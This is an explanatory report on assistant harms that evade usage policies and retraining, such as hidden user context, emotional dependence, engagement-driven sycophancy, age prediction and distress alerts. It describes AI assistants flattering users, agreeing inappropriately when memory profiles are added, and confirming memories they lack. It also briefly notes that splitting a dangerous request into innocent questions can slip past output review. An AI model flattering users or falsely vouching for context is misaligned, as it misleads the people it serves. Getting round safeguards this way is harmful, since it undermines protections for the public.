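# Assistant failures that neither usage policies nor model training fix well

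## What are policy controls and training changes, and how can a failure escape both?

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a general-purpose chat system that answers questions, gives advice or carries out tasks. When an assistant harms the person using it, the company behind it usually responds in one of two ways. It adds rules and filters around the model to prohibit the harm, or it treats the model itself as faulty and retrains it.

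Policy controls and training changes both work poorly against some harms. An answer can be sound for most people but dangerous for one person whose circumstances the model has no access to. A user can gradually come to rely too much on the assistant over months of conversations that each look fine. A company can keep choosing flattering models because flattery brings users back.

### Rules around the model

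A policy control is a rule or filter that a company applies around the model, such as a usage policy, a content classifier, a refusal rule or an age limit. The company first lists what it forbids. A classifier, typically a smaller model trained on labelled examples, then estimates the probability that the user's request or the assistant's draft answer belongs in a forbidden category. If the probability exceeds a threshold, the software blocks the answer or sends the conversation to a human reviewer.

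Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, describe a fuller set of safeguards for Google DeepMind. It adds monitors that use the model's internal activations, and limits on who may use a dangerous capability, with tighter limits for users who repeatedly trigger the monitors. Red teams then try to get past all the safeguards. The paper is about harm on the scale of humanity, but the same safeguards can also enforce everyday rules about weapons or self-harm.

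Developers also train the model itself to refuse harmful requests. This uses training to enforce a rule, so, as with any filter, somebody has to be able to say which requests or answers are bad.

### Changes to the model

A training change alters the model's own behaviour through fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) or reinforcement learning (adjusting the model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely). The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, and *Alignment as Institutional Design* (2026) describes the usual steps. A developer trains a base model on a large body of text, and human annotators rank its outputs by preference. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, on those rankings, then fine-tunes the base model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

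The reward model takes the conversation so far plus one candidate response and outputs a single number. Suppose responses A and B get the scores a and b. In the standard version, developers fit the scores so that the chance of an annotator preferring A is 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)). Equal scores mean an even chance, and a two-point lead for A means about 88%. The calculation includes nothing else, such as what the user did the next morning or whether they came back every night for a month.

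Direct preference optimisation skips the separate reward model and trains on the comparisons themselves, while constitutional AI generates training feedback from written principles. Like reward modelling, both mostly judge individual responses. *Alignment in Time* (2026) describes reward modelling as optimisation at the level of the response, and Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, add that methods based on written principles still generally focus on isolated outputs.

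Training can fix a failure only if the harm leaves a signal in the data that the optimiser can use and the cause lies in the model. If a company retrains a model but then, for its own reasons, keeps choosing whichever version has the bad habit, retraining doesn't remove the cause, which is how the company chooses versions.

### Four questions

Those requirements turn into a test for any given failure:

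1. Can someone label a single output as bad?
2. Did the model have the information it needed?
3. Does the harm appear within the span that training scores?
4. Does the cause lie in the model, or in the organisation choosing it?

Rules depend mostly on the labelling question, though a conditional rule, such as "no fasting plans for people on insulin", also requires the right information. Training depends on all four questions. Here is how one ordinary failure compares with three awkward ones.

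| Failure | One bad output? | Information available? | Harm within the scored span? | Where is the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A working recipe for a nerve agent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Model |
| A fasting plan for someone with an undisclosed eating disorder | No | No | No | Mostly the missing facts |
| Nightly reassurance that grows into emotional dependence | Rarely | In part | No | Model, product and the user's situation |
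| Praise for a weak business plan, from a model chosen for return visits | Sometimes | Yes | In part, and often with the wrong sign | Largely the organisation |

The usual fixes suit a failure like the nerve agent recipe. A reviewer can copy the answer, show it to a chemist and label it, and an annotator can mark it down without waiting for anyone to be poisoned. However, Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, cites a game-theoretic result that if an AI cannot tell benign users from malicious ones, any advice that fully helps the benign also helps the malicious. For nerve agents, a company can deal with this by refusing everyone, since hardly anyone has an honest need for the recipe.

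A user might ask for a plan to fast sixteen hours a day. The plan would be fine for most healthy adults, but it could be dangerous for someone who is recovering from an eating disorder or taking insulin. Such facts are part of user context, which covers anything about a person's health, money, relationships or state of mind that changes how a response affects them. If the user hasn't typed them, the text is identical in the safe case and the dangerous one, so any single label, safe or dangerous, will be wrong for some users. Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues (2025) make this point about medicine in *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents*. They write that offering an anxious user general health resources is helpful, but tailored diagnostic suggestions could do harm because the system lacks the subtle signals a clinician has.

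Dependence is reliance on an assistant that leaves a person worse off or less able to do without it. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, imagine someone who repeatedly asks an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply acknowledges the distress, offers a plausible reading and breaks no rule. Over many conversations, the assistant may keep validating the same account and fit its reassurance more closely to what the user accepts. This dependence would be emotional. The user may slowly become less willing to consider other views, but a reviewer has no single reply to inspect for that harm, as they would with a dangerous answer. Li and colleagues use the term "trajectory neglect" for people's tendency to underestimate harms that depend on a history of use when they assess only vivid catastrophes,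 isolated outputs or identifiable incidents.

They offer the example as an illustration of risk, and trials lasting several weeks have only begun to test how often anything like it happens. The cause is also unclear. If a user becomes more isolated while using an assistant, the assistant may be contributing, the user may be turning to it because they were already isolated, or both. Memory features, where a company switches them on, carry some of the history from one session to the next, but they don't track whether the user has stopped phoning people.

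Approval-seeking, or sycophancy, is agreement or flattery beyond what the facts or the user's interests support. For example, a user describes a plan to leave a salaried job and open a shop, and the assistant calls it inspired even though the figures it was given don't add up. A reviewer could mark down an obvious case, but mild flattery is hard to tell from tact. Training is part of the cause, since Li and colleagues cite research that found preference-based training can favour answers that match a user's beliefs over truthful ones.

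Suppose the company corrects that. It now has a franker version and a warmer version, and it runs an A/B test, giving each to randomly chosen users. It compares them on an engagement metric, which measures how often or how long people use the product, such as the share who return the next day. If the warmer version scores higher, the company ships it, and the next round of testing selects the same way. The best-known case of an approval-seeking model is the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which OpenAI withdrew. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) traces how the user's interest gets lost as platforms and markets turn it into metrics. A wish for meaningful connection becomes "daily active users" at the platform, and eventually quarterly revenue in the market. An AI system can match its operator's intentions perfectly and still do harm if those numbers are what the operator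 wants.

### Structural risk and layers of evaluation

The idea that some harms have no single faulty part predates today's assistants. In 2019, people commonly sorted AI risks into misuse, where a person does something bad with a system, and accidents, where the system misbehaves. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both categories direct attention to the last step in a causal chain. Their example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the emergency brake off under pressure that better vision would not have removed. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars, and they felt they had to impress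 a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe called risks of this kind structural because they come from the incentives and surroundings in which people build and use a technology. Such risks often stay about as large after any one person changes their behaviour. Shah and colleagues later defined structural risks in a way that comes close to describing failures that escape both policy controls and training changes. They are harms from the interplay of several people, organisations or AI systems that nobody could have prevented just by changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls. Shah and colleagues left these risks out of scope because they often require new norms or institutions, which a developer struggles to supply. That is reasonable for a technical plan, but it means someone else has to address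 the risks.

Structural risk fits the assistant failures only loosely, though. A leading example for Zwetsloot and Dafoe was nuclear deterrence, where states can feel pushed to escalate even when their motives are defensive. One company could stop choosing models by how often users return, and the structural question is whether it would then lose its users to a rival that continued. The fasting plan is barely structural, because nobody's incentives make it dangerous.

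In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) divide safety evaluation into three layers. Tests at the capability layer cover the system and its outputs in isolation. The human interaction layer adds the people using the system, with their goals and circumstances, and the systemic impact layer adds society, the economy and the natural environment. Whether a false statement misleads anyone, for instance, depends partly on who reads it and in what setting, and some effects on people appear only over time. The group surveyed the safety evaluations it knew of up to October 2023 and found that most were at the capability layer. Few tested human interaction, where hidden user context and dependence would show up. Approval-seeking fits the layers only partly, because flattery can be detected in outputs at the capability layer, but the layers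 classify effects and don't include a company's choice of model.

### Is this just misalignment?

Researchers disagree about what "alignment" covers. Their definitions affect whether all three failures count as alignment problems, and whether better alignment would fix them.

Shah and colleagues define misalignment narrowly, as an AI system knowingly causing harm against its developer's intent (with a generous reading of "knowingly"). They would class the fasting plan as a mistake, which is a separate category, and a flattering model that performs as its developer hoped is hard to call misaligned under their definition. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position: 'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, find that "alignment" is used in at least three senses: reliably doing the task, avoiding bad social effects once deployed, and not taking over. A recommender system that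 maximises clicks but causes addiction may well succeed in the first sense and fail in the second.

Other writers define alignment more broadly. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) treats it as a relation among the AI, the user, the developer and society, and lists favouring the developer at the user's expense as one way it can fail. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, takes up a later version of this scheme. The developer chose, and may revise, every feature of an assistant that a user deals with, so correcting only the AI's behaviour leaves the developer's choices unchanged. On this view, approval-seeking is clearly misalignment, but retraining alone won't fix it.

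LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, comes closest to the four questions. Misalignment can arise along three axes: the objectives a system optimises, the information that passes between people and the system, and the principals, meaning the people whose interests count. Progress on one axis doesn't guarantee progress on the others. The three assistant failures fit these axes fairly well. In the dependence case, the system optimises immediate approval as a proxy for long-term benefit. In approval-seeking, the company's interests conflict with the user's. The fasting plan is a failure of information because the system lacks facts about the person, though LaCroix worries mostly about people who can't see into the system. LaCroix concludes that alignment is a matter of governance, which means deciding what is aligned enough,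 for whom, and with what trade-offs.

Denton and colleagues are more optimistic about training. They call alignment one key point of intervention among many and want developers to extend it to long-term effects. Großmann is more pessimistic, arguing that success at one level, such as the single model, doesn't guarantee success at the next. Großmann also warns that a harmful outcome doesn't by itself show that a system was misaligned, and that anyone who reasons backwards from outcomes can explain every failure as misalignment. Similarly, a harmful outcome doesn't by itself show that a failure escaped both policy controls and training, so the four-question test is useful only if people answer it from what was knowable at the time.

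### A matter of degree

None of the three failures escapes completely. A developer can train an assistant to ask about medical conditions before it writes a fasting plan, which elicits some of the missing facts, but not from a user who lies or doesn't know. A developer can also score whole conversations instead of single replies, which can catch an exchange that goes wrong within an hour, but not one that goes wrong over three months. Training can reduce sycophancy even when the company's choice of metric encourages it. Großmann grants that developers can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, concedes that a category of risks where structural causes are "especially important" would have vague boundaries.

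Individually safe answers can also combine to reveal harmful information, according to work that Großmann cites. Someone who splits a request for the nerve agent recipe into enough innocent-looking chemistry questions may never receive an output that a reviewer could label as bad.

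## What can be done when the same answer helps one user and harms another?

When a healthy person and someone who takes insulin type the same request for a fasting plan, the model assigns the same probabilities to the possible answers. Their answers may still be worded differently, because the software usually picks words with some randomness, but that randomness is unrelated to who takes insulin.

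More training doesn't help with this. Training changes how the model turns text into answers, so it can give both people a better answer, but it can't give the office worker one answer and the person on insulin another. Call the text x, a user's circumstances u, and the value of answer y to that user V(y, u). Even perfect training can only find the y that maximises

Σ P(u | x) · V(y, u),

where the sum runs over all the circumstances a user might be in and P(u | x) is the share of people sending x who are in circumstances u. A better model may estimate those shares more accurately. It still has no way to tell which of those people is typing.

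The text x includes everything the model receives, such as the company's instructions, earlier messages and any stored notes about the user. Two users' requests rarely match word for word, and a phrase like "before my weigh-in" changes the probability that the answer would harm the person asking, so a more capable model can make some use of such hints. When there are no hints, someone has to add information to x.

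Changing passwords is good advice for most people who think someone is spying on them. But NYU's *When AI gives advice, correct is not enough*, a summary of research on technology-facilitated abuse, points out that the right advice depends on who controls the device. If an abusive partner controls it, a change could reveal the user's intentions, provoke retaliation or destroy evidence.

### What the missing facts cost

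In an invented example, 1,000 people send the same request, and 20 of them are vulnerable. A full answer is worth +1 to each of the other 980 and −30 to each vulnerable person. A cautious answer, vaguer and full of advice to see a doctor, is worth +0.3 to each of the 980 and −3 to each vulnerable person.

| Who gets which answer | Value to the 980 | Value to the 20 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets the full answer | 980 | −600 | 380 |
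| Everyone gets the cautious answer | 294 | −60 | 234 |
| Only the vulnerable get the cautious answer | 980 | −60 | 920 |
| An imperfect detector decides | about 946 | −168 | about 778 |

If the model can't tell people apart, the full answer scores higher, even though it seriously harms 20 people. Having the missing facts would raise the score by 540 points, from 380 to 920. Training could recover some of those points by finding a third answer that scores higher than both, such as a full plan with a prominent warning about insulin, but it can't teach the model to tell people apart without those facts.

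The best rule also depends on the share of users who are vulnerable. If that share is p, the full answer is worth 1 − 31p per person and the cautious one 0.3 − 3.3p. These are equal when p is about 2.5%, and above that the cautious answer is worth more. So a general assistant and an app for people with diabetes could run the same model and rightly use opposite rules.

Adding up the points assumes that many small gains can make up for a few large losses, and not everyone accepts that. If vulnerable users' losses count double, giving everyone the full answer scores −220 and giving everyone the cautious answer scores 174.

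A detector that flags 80% of vulnerable users (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves 95% of the others alone (its specificity) would catch 16 of the 20 and wrongly flag 49 of the 980. Three in four of the people it flags wouldn't be vulnerable, but the total would still be about 778, because a false alarm lowers it by only 0.7 points and a missed vulnerable person lowers it by 27. It would take almost 39 false alarms to do as much damage as one miss.

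That only works because a flag leads to nothing worse than a more careful answer. If a flag means showing an ID or having a stranger read your chat, false alarms do much more harm.

### How much a safety rating depends on the user

Those values are made up, but researchers can measure how much a safety rating changes when the judge knows about the user. Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, did this for advice on health and personal finance. They collected 2,700 Reddit posts and used language models to turn those seeking advice into general questions. Two researchers then picked six questions for each of eight themes, such as managing debt or buying a home.

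To get realistic users, the team recruited people through Prolific, an online platform for finding study participants. The recruits had postgraduate degrees and reported professional experience in healthcare or financial advising. They invented clients of low, medium and high vulnerability, first describing each client and how unsafe advice could harm them, then filling in 14 facts, such as income and debts. A highly vulnerable client had several problems that made each other worse, such as a chronic illness, little money and nobody to turn to. The researchers kept the three best profiles per vulnerability level for each theme.

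GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the bare questions. OpenAI's o3 rated each answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), based on how likely and severe any harm would be and whether the answer included adequate safeguards. In the context-blind condition, o3 rated the answer for a generic user, while in the context-aware condition it rated the same answer for a person described in one of the profiles.

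The context-blind judge scored the answers at about 5, or "safe". Given a low-vulnerability profile, the same answers scored 5 to 6, so the blind rating was slightly too harsh, if anything. With a medium-vulnerability profile, financial advice scored about the same as before and health advice about a point lower. For highly vulnerable clients, the score fell to 3, or "somewhat unsafe", in both domains and for all three models.

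In practice, users may mention facts about themselves when they ask a question, so the team also added one, three or five facts from a profile to each question and collected new answers. In one version, they first added the facts that professionals considered most relevant to safe advice. In the other, they started with the facts that regular users of language models (100 per theme) said they'd be most likely to mention.

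This helped only somewhat. For highly vulnerable clients, the score rose from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the context-blind rating. The order made no significant difference because the professionals' and users' lists were so similar. On average, they shared 4.5 of the top five facts for health and 3.75 for finance. People apparently know what matters, but they were reporting what they *would* disclose, which may not be what they type when they're worried about money.

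The researchers didn't check the o3 judge against human experts, and they warn that the exact size of the effect depends on the judge, its instructions and the scale. They are somewhat reassured that the pattern was consistent across three models and two domains. But the same judge rated everything, so this is weaker support than it sounds. If o3 tends to mark an answer down whenever a profile lists a lot of troubles, the pattern would look just as consistent. The direction of the effect is easy to believe, but the two-point drop is much less certain, and three invented clients per level can't show how many real users face such a drop.

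Testing against user profiles is still worthwhile because it shows developers which questions are dangerous for which users. But it doesn't give the model any facts about the people who use it after release.

### Asking the user

The simplest way to get a missing fact about a user is to ask for it. In *Personalized Safety in LLMs*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much such facts help and then built a system to ask for them. Their benchmark, PENGUIN, has 14,000 scenarios drawn from Reddit posts and synthetic examples, in seven domains including health, money and relationships. Each scenario pairs a question, such as whether to leave a partner of five years, with up to ten facts about the person asking, like their age, job, emotional state and any history of self-harm.

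Six models answered with and without facts about the user's circumstances. With the facts, their average safety score rose from 2.79 to 4.00 on a 5-point scale. That's a big gain, but part of it comes from how the score is defined. Wu and colleagues combine sensitivity to risk, empathy, and how well the answer fits the user's circumstances, so an answer written without knowing those circumstances will score lower on fit whether or not it's dangerous.

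Users don't provide all the relevant facts up front, so the team also built RAISE, which chooses what to ask them and doesn't require retraining the model. Before release, a planner guided by a language model searches through possible orders of questions and stores the one that raises the safety score most within a limited number of questions. When a user writes in, RAISE looks up the stored order for a similar request and asks for one fact at a time. After each reply, a separate module checks whether there's enough information to answer safely.

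Without any facts about the user, the models averaged 2.86 in this test. Letting them wait to answer until they had enough information raised the score to 3.56, and adding the planner raised it to 3.77, with an average of 2.7 questions per user. Most of the improvement therefore came from waiting, and the planner's choice of questions added less. This is encouraging for developers, since a rule like "find out more before you answer" is much easier to build than a planner.

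However, a benchmark can answer every question from the stored profile, while real people lie, misunderstand, or get annoyed and leave. In the invented example, suppose the assistant asks all 1,000 people whether they have a relevant condition, 16 of the 20 vulnerable people say yes, and nobody else does. The total is 812, a little better than the detector. If we subtract 0.1 points per person for the time and awkwardness of being asked, it drops to 712. The deduction would have to exceed 0.43 points per person before the assistant did better by giving everyone the full answer straight away.

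Asking users about themselves also intrudes on their privacy. The assistant has to ask 1,000 people about their health to find 20, and the facts that matter most for safety are often the ones people least want on a company's servers. A short standard questionnaire won't work either. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2026), which extends this research to models that handle images, argues that risk depends on how a person's attributes interact with their situation. Being unemployed, for example, matters a lot for a question about a loan but hardly at all for one about a sprained ankle.

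The assistant can put the condition in the answer, such as "don't follow this fasting plan if you take insulin or have had an eating disorder," so that users can check whether it applies to them without disclosing anything. This takes little effort and should probably be standard for risky advice. But the judge in the experiment by Kempermann and colleagues took an answer's safeguards into account and still gave a 3 for the most vulnerable clients, so whatever general warnings the models were writing in 2025 weren't enough by that measure. A warning about eating disorders also relies on the judgement of someone who may want to fast because of their illness.

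### Remembering the user

With memory, the user doesn't have to answer the same question every time. The software saves notes from earlier sessions, or retrieves parts of those sessions, and adds them to the text the model receives. Somebody who mentioned insulin in March can ask about fasting in June and get an answer that takes the insulin into account. If the notes are accurate and the model uses them, the gain should be similar in kind to the one PENGUIN measured by supplying the facts directly.

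A profile that contains a user's medical conditions usually also contains their opinions, their plans and what they're proud of, so a model that can use it to be careful with the user can also use it to tell them what they want to hear.

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested this with real conversations. For two weeks, 38 American college students used the researchers' chatbot for whatever they'd normally ask an assistant, averaging 90 queries each. The researchers then had five models give advice on personal dilemmas, with and without context from the students' conversations. To measure how readily the models sided with the person asking, they checked whether each response suggested that the person had done anything wrong.

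A memory profile, which condenses the conversations into the main facts about a user, increased this kind of agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. Llama 4 Scout showed no significant change with a profile, but its agreement rose 25% with the raw conversations. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change with either. Some of the effect was unrelated to the user, since Llama 4 Scout also became 15% more agreeable after synthetic conversations.

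More agreement isn't always bad, since the user may be right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts only inappropriate agreement, where the model goes along with a claim it should have corrected or questioned. The Meta team wrote 3,298 messages to invite such agreement, each fitted to a synthetic person, and tested 14 models. Putting a one-paragraph profile of that person directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points.

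The comparisons in that study make it convincing. A profile of the wrong person had little effect, and a long conversation about maths, science and coding slightly reduced inappropriate agreement, so the cause isn't just more text. Personal conversation raised the rate by about 2 points even when it came from somebody else. The profile's effect also shrank when 32,000 tokens (word fragments) of other conversation came between the profile and the message.

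All 14 models got worse with the matching profile, by anywhere from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. That range suggests that memory doesn't have to make a model sycophantic, and that developers can train much of the sycophancy away. But on average, the profile had almost exactly the same effect on high-stakes claims as on medium-stakes ones, with no sign of greater caution when more was at stake. Bhattacharjee and colleagues caution that they used synthetic people and deliberately tempting messages, so the figures don't measure how often this happens to real users.

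Assistants with memory can also confirm memories they don't have. *OP-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for such assistants, includes tests for this. For example, a user might write, "As I told you, my doctor said fasting was fine." If the assistant says it remembers this when it doesn't, it vouches for false context that the user supplied.

The Meta researchers suggest leaving the profile out when the task calls for correction or disagreement. That would reduce the flattery, but it would also remove safety facts such as the user's insulin use. A better design might keep safety facts separate from the rest of the profile. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes updates that move in this direction. According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *OpenAI Improves ChatGPT to Recognize Harmful Intent Over Time*, a specialised model writes brief factual notes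 on relevant earlier context, and OpenAI doesn't intend them for personalisation or long-term memory. OpenAI found no meaningful user preference between replies with and without the added context. That's good evidence that the notes don't spoil ordinary conversations, but it doesn't show whether they prevent harm.

Storing facts about users is also risky. If a user's partner has access to their phone, an assistant that remembers last month's question about finding a shelter could put the user in more danger than one that doesn't.

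### Predicting the user's age

A company can also try to infer what users haven't told it. Age is the clearest example, because OpenAI now estimates it across ChatGPT's consumer plans. OpenAI said in *Building towards age prediction* (2025) that it would put teen safety ahead of privacy and freedom where they conflict, and it began the rollout in January 2026. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) explains that a model estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18 from signals such as how long the account has existed, the times of day it's active, usage patterns and the age the user gave. The company's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also lists the general topics a person talks about.

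If a user's estimated age is under 18, ChatGPT switches on extra protections, including showing less content that promotes unhealthy dieting. When it isn't confident about the user's age, it defaults to the safer version. Since August 2026, these protections have been part of a package that OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) presents as built for learning. They could help with the fasting plan, because a 14-year-old who never mentions their age might get a more careful answer.

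The system sometimes mistakes minors for adults and adults for minors. The Decoder, drawing on Wall Street Journal reporting, says it misclassified minors as adults in roughly 12% of cases. With about 100 million underage users a week, about 12 million would get the adult version. The figure predates the launch of ChatGPT for Teens, so the current rate may be different.

Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, describes how testers at Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews technology for families, tried to get ChatGPT to classify them as teenagers. Over a week, they sent roughly 1,000 messages from accounts registered to adults, mentioning puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. None of the accounts switched to the teen version, even after the testers repeatedly wrote that they were 13 and the chatbot acknowledged this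 in its replies.

This doesn't give an error rate, because a handful of test accounts can't represent millions of teenagers, and a week may be too short for a system that relies on usage patterns over time. But it does show that the system that sets the protections didn't act on the user's age, even though the age was in the conversation available to the model writing the reply. OpenAI could presumably fix that by connecting the two, though it would then have to decide how to treat adults who type "I'm 13" as a joke or while writing a story.

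The opposite mistake, treating an adult as a teenager, creates a privacy problem. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that some adults were put in the teen version and must prove their age to Persona, an outside company, with a selfie or government ID to get out. OpenAI says that Persona deletes these within seven days and that OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age estimate. That limits the harm, but adults who don't want to share a selfie or ID remain restricted.

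Even a perfect age predictor would solve only a small part of the problem. An assistant that relied on it would treat a healthy 17-year-old athlete as someone who needs protection and give a 40-year-old with diabetes the adult fasting plan.

### Detecting distress

Distress is closer to what makes an answer dangerous, but it's harder to detect and changes from day to day. When ChatGPT's systems detect signs of acute distress on a teenager's account, they can alert a parent who has linked their account to it. In May 2026 OpenAI added a version for adults. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), a user can nominate one adult, who has to accept. If automated monitoring detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify that person. Trained staff then review the situation, aiming to do so within an hour, and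 decide whether to send the contact a brief message.

The human review makes sense because these situations are so rare. If only 1 person in 1,000 were in serious danger, the detector from the invented example would wrongly flag about 50 people in every 1,000, so about 98 of every 100 flags would be false. A company can't send that many alarming messages to people's friends. But the review also means that someone at the company reads what may be the most private thing a user has ever written. OpenAI limits further exposure by giving the contact only the general reason and no transcript. The feature is also voluntary, and it won't reach people who never set it up or who have nobody to nominate.

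Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT's parental alerts for its 2026 assessment, *ChatGPT for Teens*. Testers set up more than a dozen new teen accounts, linked each one to a parent account, and played teenagers in crisis. No parent account received an alert, even though the testers explicitly disclosed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating in every conversation. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour.

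While reviewing the findings, OpenAI disclosed that accounts need to be linked for about three hours before alerts work, which may be part of the explanation. Some of the test accounts hadn't been linked that long, but others had. Alerts did arrive on two accounts that the testers had used for weeks. On one, psychiatrists had judged in advance that 541 of 990 prompts warranted crisis resources, and the parent got two alerts, one of them three days late. On the other, tested after the August launch, 251 of 450 prompts warranted them, and two alerts arrived within the hour.

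Common Sense Media concludes that alerts seem to depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is. That's plausible, but two accounts with alerts are weak evidence of how the system works internally. It's safer to conclude that parents shouldn't take the absence of an alert as a sign that all is well. Other testing also supports this caution. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Generated a Zero-Calorie Meal Plan* (2026) reports that parental alerts varied across four countries in a study by the Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group.

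OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing error rates. When the teen version launched, Common Sense Media's *What We Still Need to Know About the New ChatGPT for Teens* listed what outsiders couldn't tell, including how well the company detects teenagers who gave a false age and how often it fails to send an alert when it should. Without the equivalents of sensitivity and specificity, outsiders can't repeat the invented example's calculation for the real product.

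Detection also helps only if the model then responds well. Fowler reports that, on prompts clinicians had marked as warranting a crisis resource, ChatGPT named a hotline in 33% of responses before the teen version launched and 23% afterwards. Referrals to a specific professional fell from 68% to 58%, although ChatGPT more often encouraged teenagers to talk to a trusted adult. The underlying model may have changed between the two rounds of testing, so the new settings may not have caused these declines. Either way, the need for a crisis resource was evident from the prompts, so this is an ordinary failure that a developer can label, score and train against.

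Less obvious signs are harder to recognise. Common Sense Media (2025) had earlier found that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI had improved at handling explicit talk of suicide and self-harm, but consistently failed to recognise other mental health conditions that affect young people. For example, someone with an eating disorder may ask about calories and never write anything more alarming.

### What stays hidden

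An assistant can't learn some facts by asking more questions or perfectly remembering the answers, because the user doesn't know them either. A person with undiagnosed diabetes will sincerely say that they have no medical conditions. Someone whose partner has put spyware on their phone will say that only they can read their messages. A doctor might order a blood test, but a chat system can only suggest one. For a risky enough plan, the assistant may therefore have to recommend a check-up to everyone, even though most of them won't need it.

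Other facts stay hidden because people don't want to share them. One of Common Sense Media's invented teenagers had been purging for a year and had a careful routine for hiding it from her family. A real person like that has reason to hide it from an assistant too, especially if she thinks it might tell her parents. Stronger detection could therefore make some users say less or move to a product without monitoring. Whether alerts do more good than harm depends heavily on how many users would do this, which is still unknown.

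Sometimes those users would be right to keep quiet. Another test character was a suicidal 14-year-old living with an abusive father, and one of her messages said he would kill her if ChatGPT contacted him. Alerting a parent is probably the right response for most families, but for her it could be the most dangerous one available. A parent's and child's linked accounts look the same whether or not the parent is the threat.

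## What happens to users' social lives and attachments over weeks of use?

A person who asks an assistant for help every evening may gradually ask friends for help less often, which can become social dependence. They may also come to miss the assistant when it isn't available, which can become emotional dependence. Both take time to develop, so researchers have to follow the same people for weeks or months.

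Studies often report results in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how much people differ from one another. If a change lowers loneliness by 0.10 SD, a person who would have been in the middle ends up less lonely than about 54% of people who didn't get the change, instead of 50%. Researchers can attribute later differences to the assistant when they randomly assign how much each person uses it. When people decide for themselves, the heavy users may have been lonelier to begin with.

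### Two weeks without AI

For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for either one day or fourteen. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses of AI services and checked each person's list of ChatGPT conversations for use on other devices.

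Few of these people were looking for a companion. About 84% said they used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, and only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection.

Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the two-week group than in the one-day group. The two-week group also met more people in person (0.18 SD) and felt more supported (0.10 SD). Two weeks after they could use AI again, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 SD among the 442 people who answered a follow-up survey. But giving up AI had no significant effect on people's emotional state or general psychological well-being, and they spent about as much time working as before.

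The most likely explanation is that people asked each other for things they would normally have asked ChatGPT, such as recipes from relatives or ideas from colleagues. Of the two-week group's written answers, 7.7% explicitly mentioned this. About 42% described better social interactions, and about as many reported little or no change. Loneliness fell more among people who'd had their accounts for longer, but how many minutes a day they used AI made no difference. That would fit a habit that builds up slowly, though people who signed up early may also differ in other ways.

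This is the best evidence so far that ordinary, practical use affects people's social lives, but it has weaknesses. The participants knew which group they were in and rated their own loneliness, so some may have made more effort to see friends because they thought that was the study's purpose. About 86% of the two-week group finished, compared with 74% of the one-day group. If the less lonely people in the one-day group were more likely to drop out, the effect would look bigger than it was. Zhao and colleagues got similar results when they reweighted the data for dropout, which is reassuring, but reweighting can only correct for measured differences.

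The trial was also open only to people willing to give up AI for $40 a week. That probably excluded those who would have found giving it up hardest, so the trial provides little evidence about strong dependence.

### A month with a chatbot

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, ran the opposite experiment. They assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika, a popular companion app, or to play word games such as Wordle, for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or how people thought the activity had affected their relationships. But with fewer than 80 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed an effect as small as the one Zhao and colleagues found.

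The Replika group did report a stronger wish for company, scoring 1.95 on a five-point scale after a week, compared with 1.46 for the word-game group. The difference was similar after two weeks and had disappeared by the end. It's hard to know whether this was good, because the questions asked whether people wanted or needed someone to talk to right now. A higher score could mean a healthy desire for human contact or an unmet need for it.

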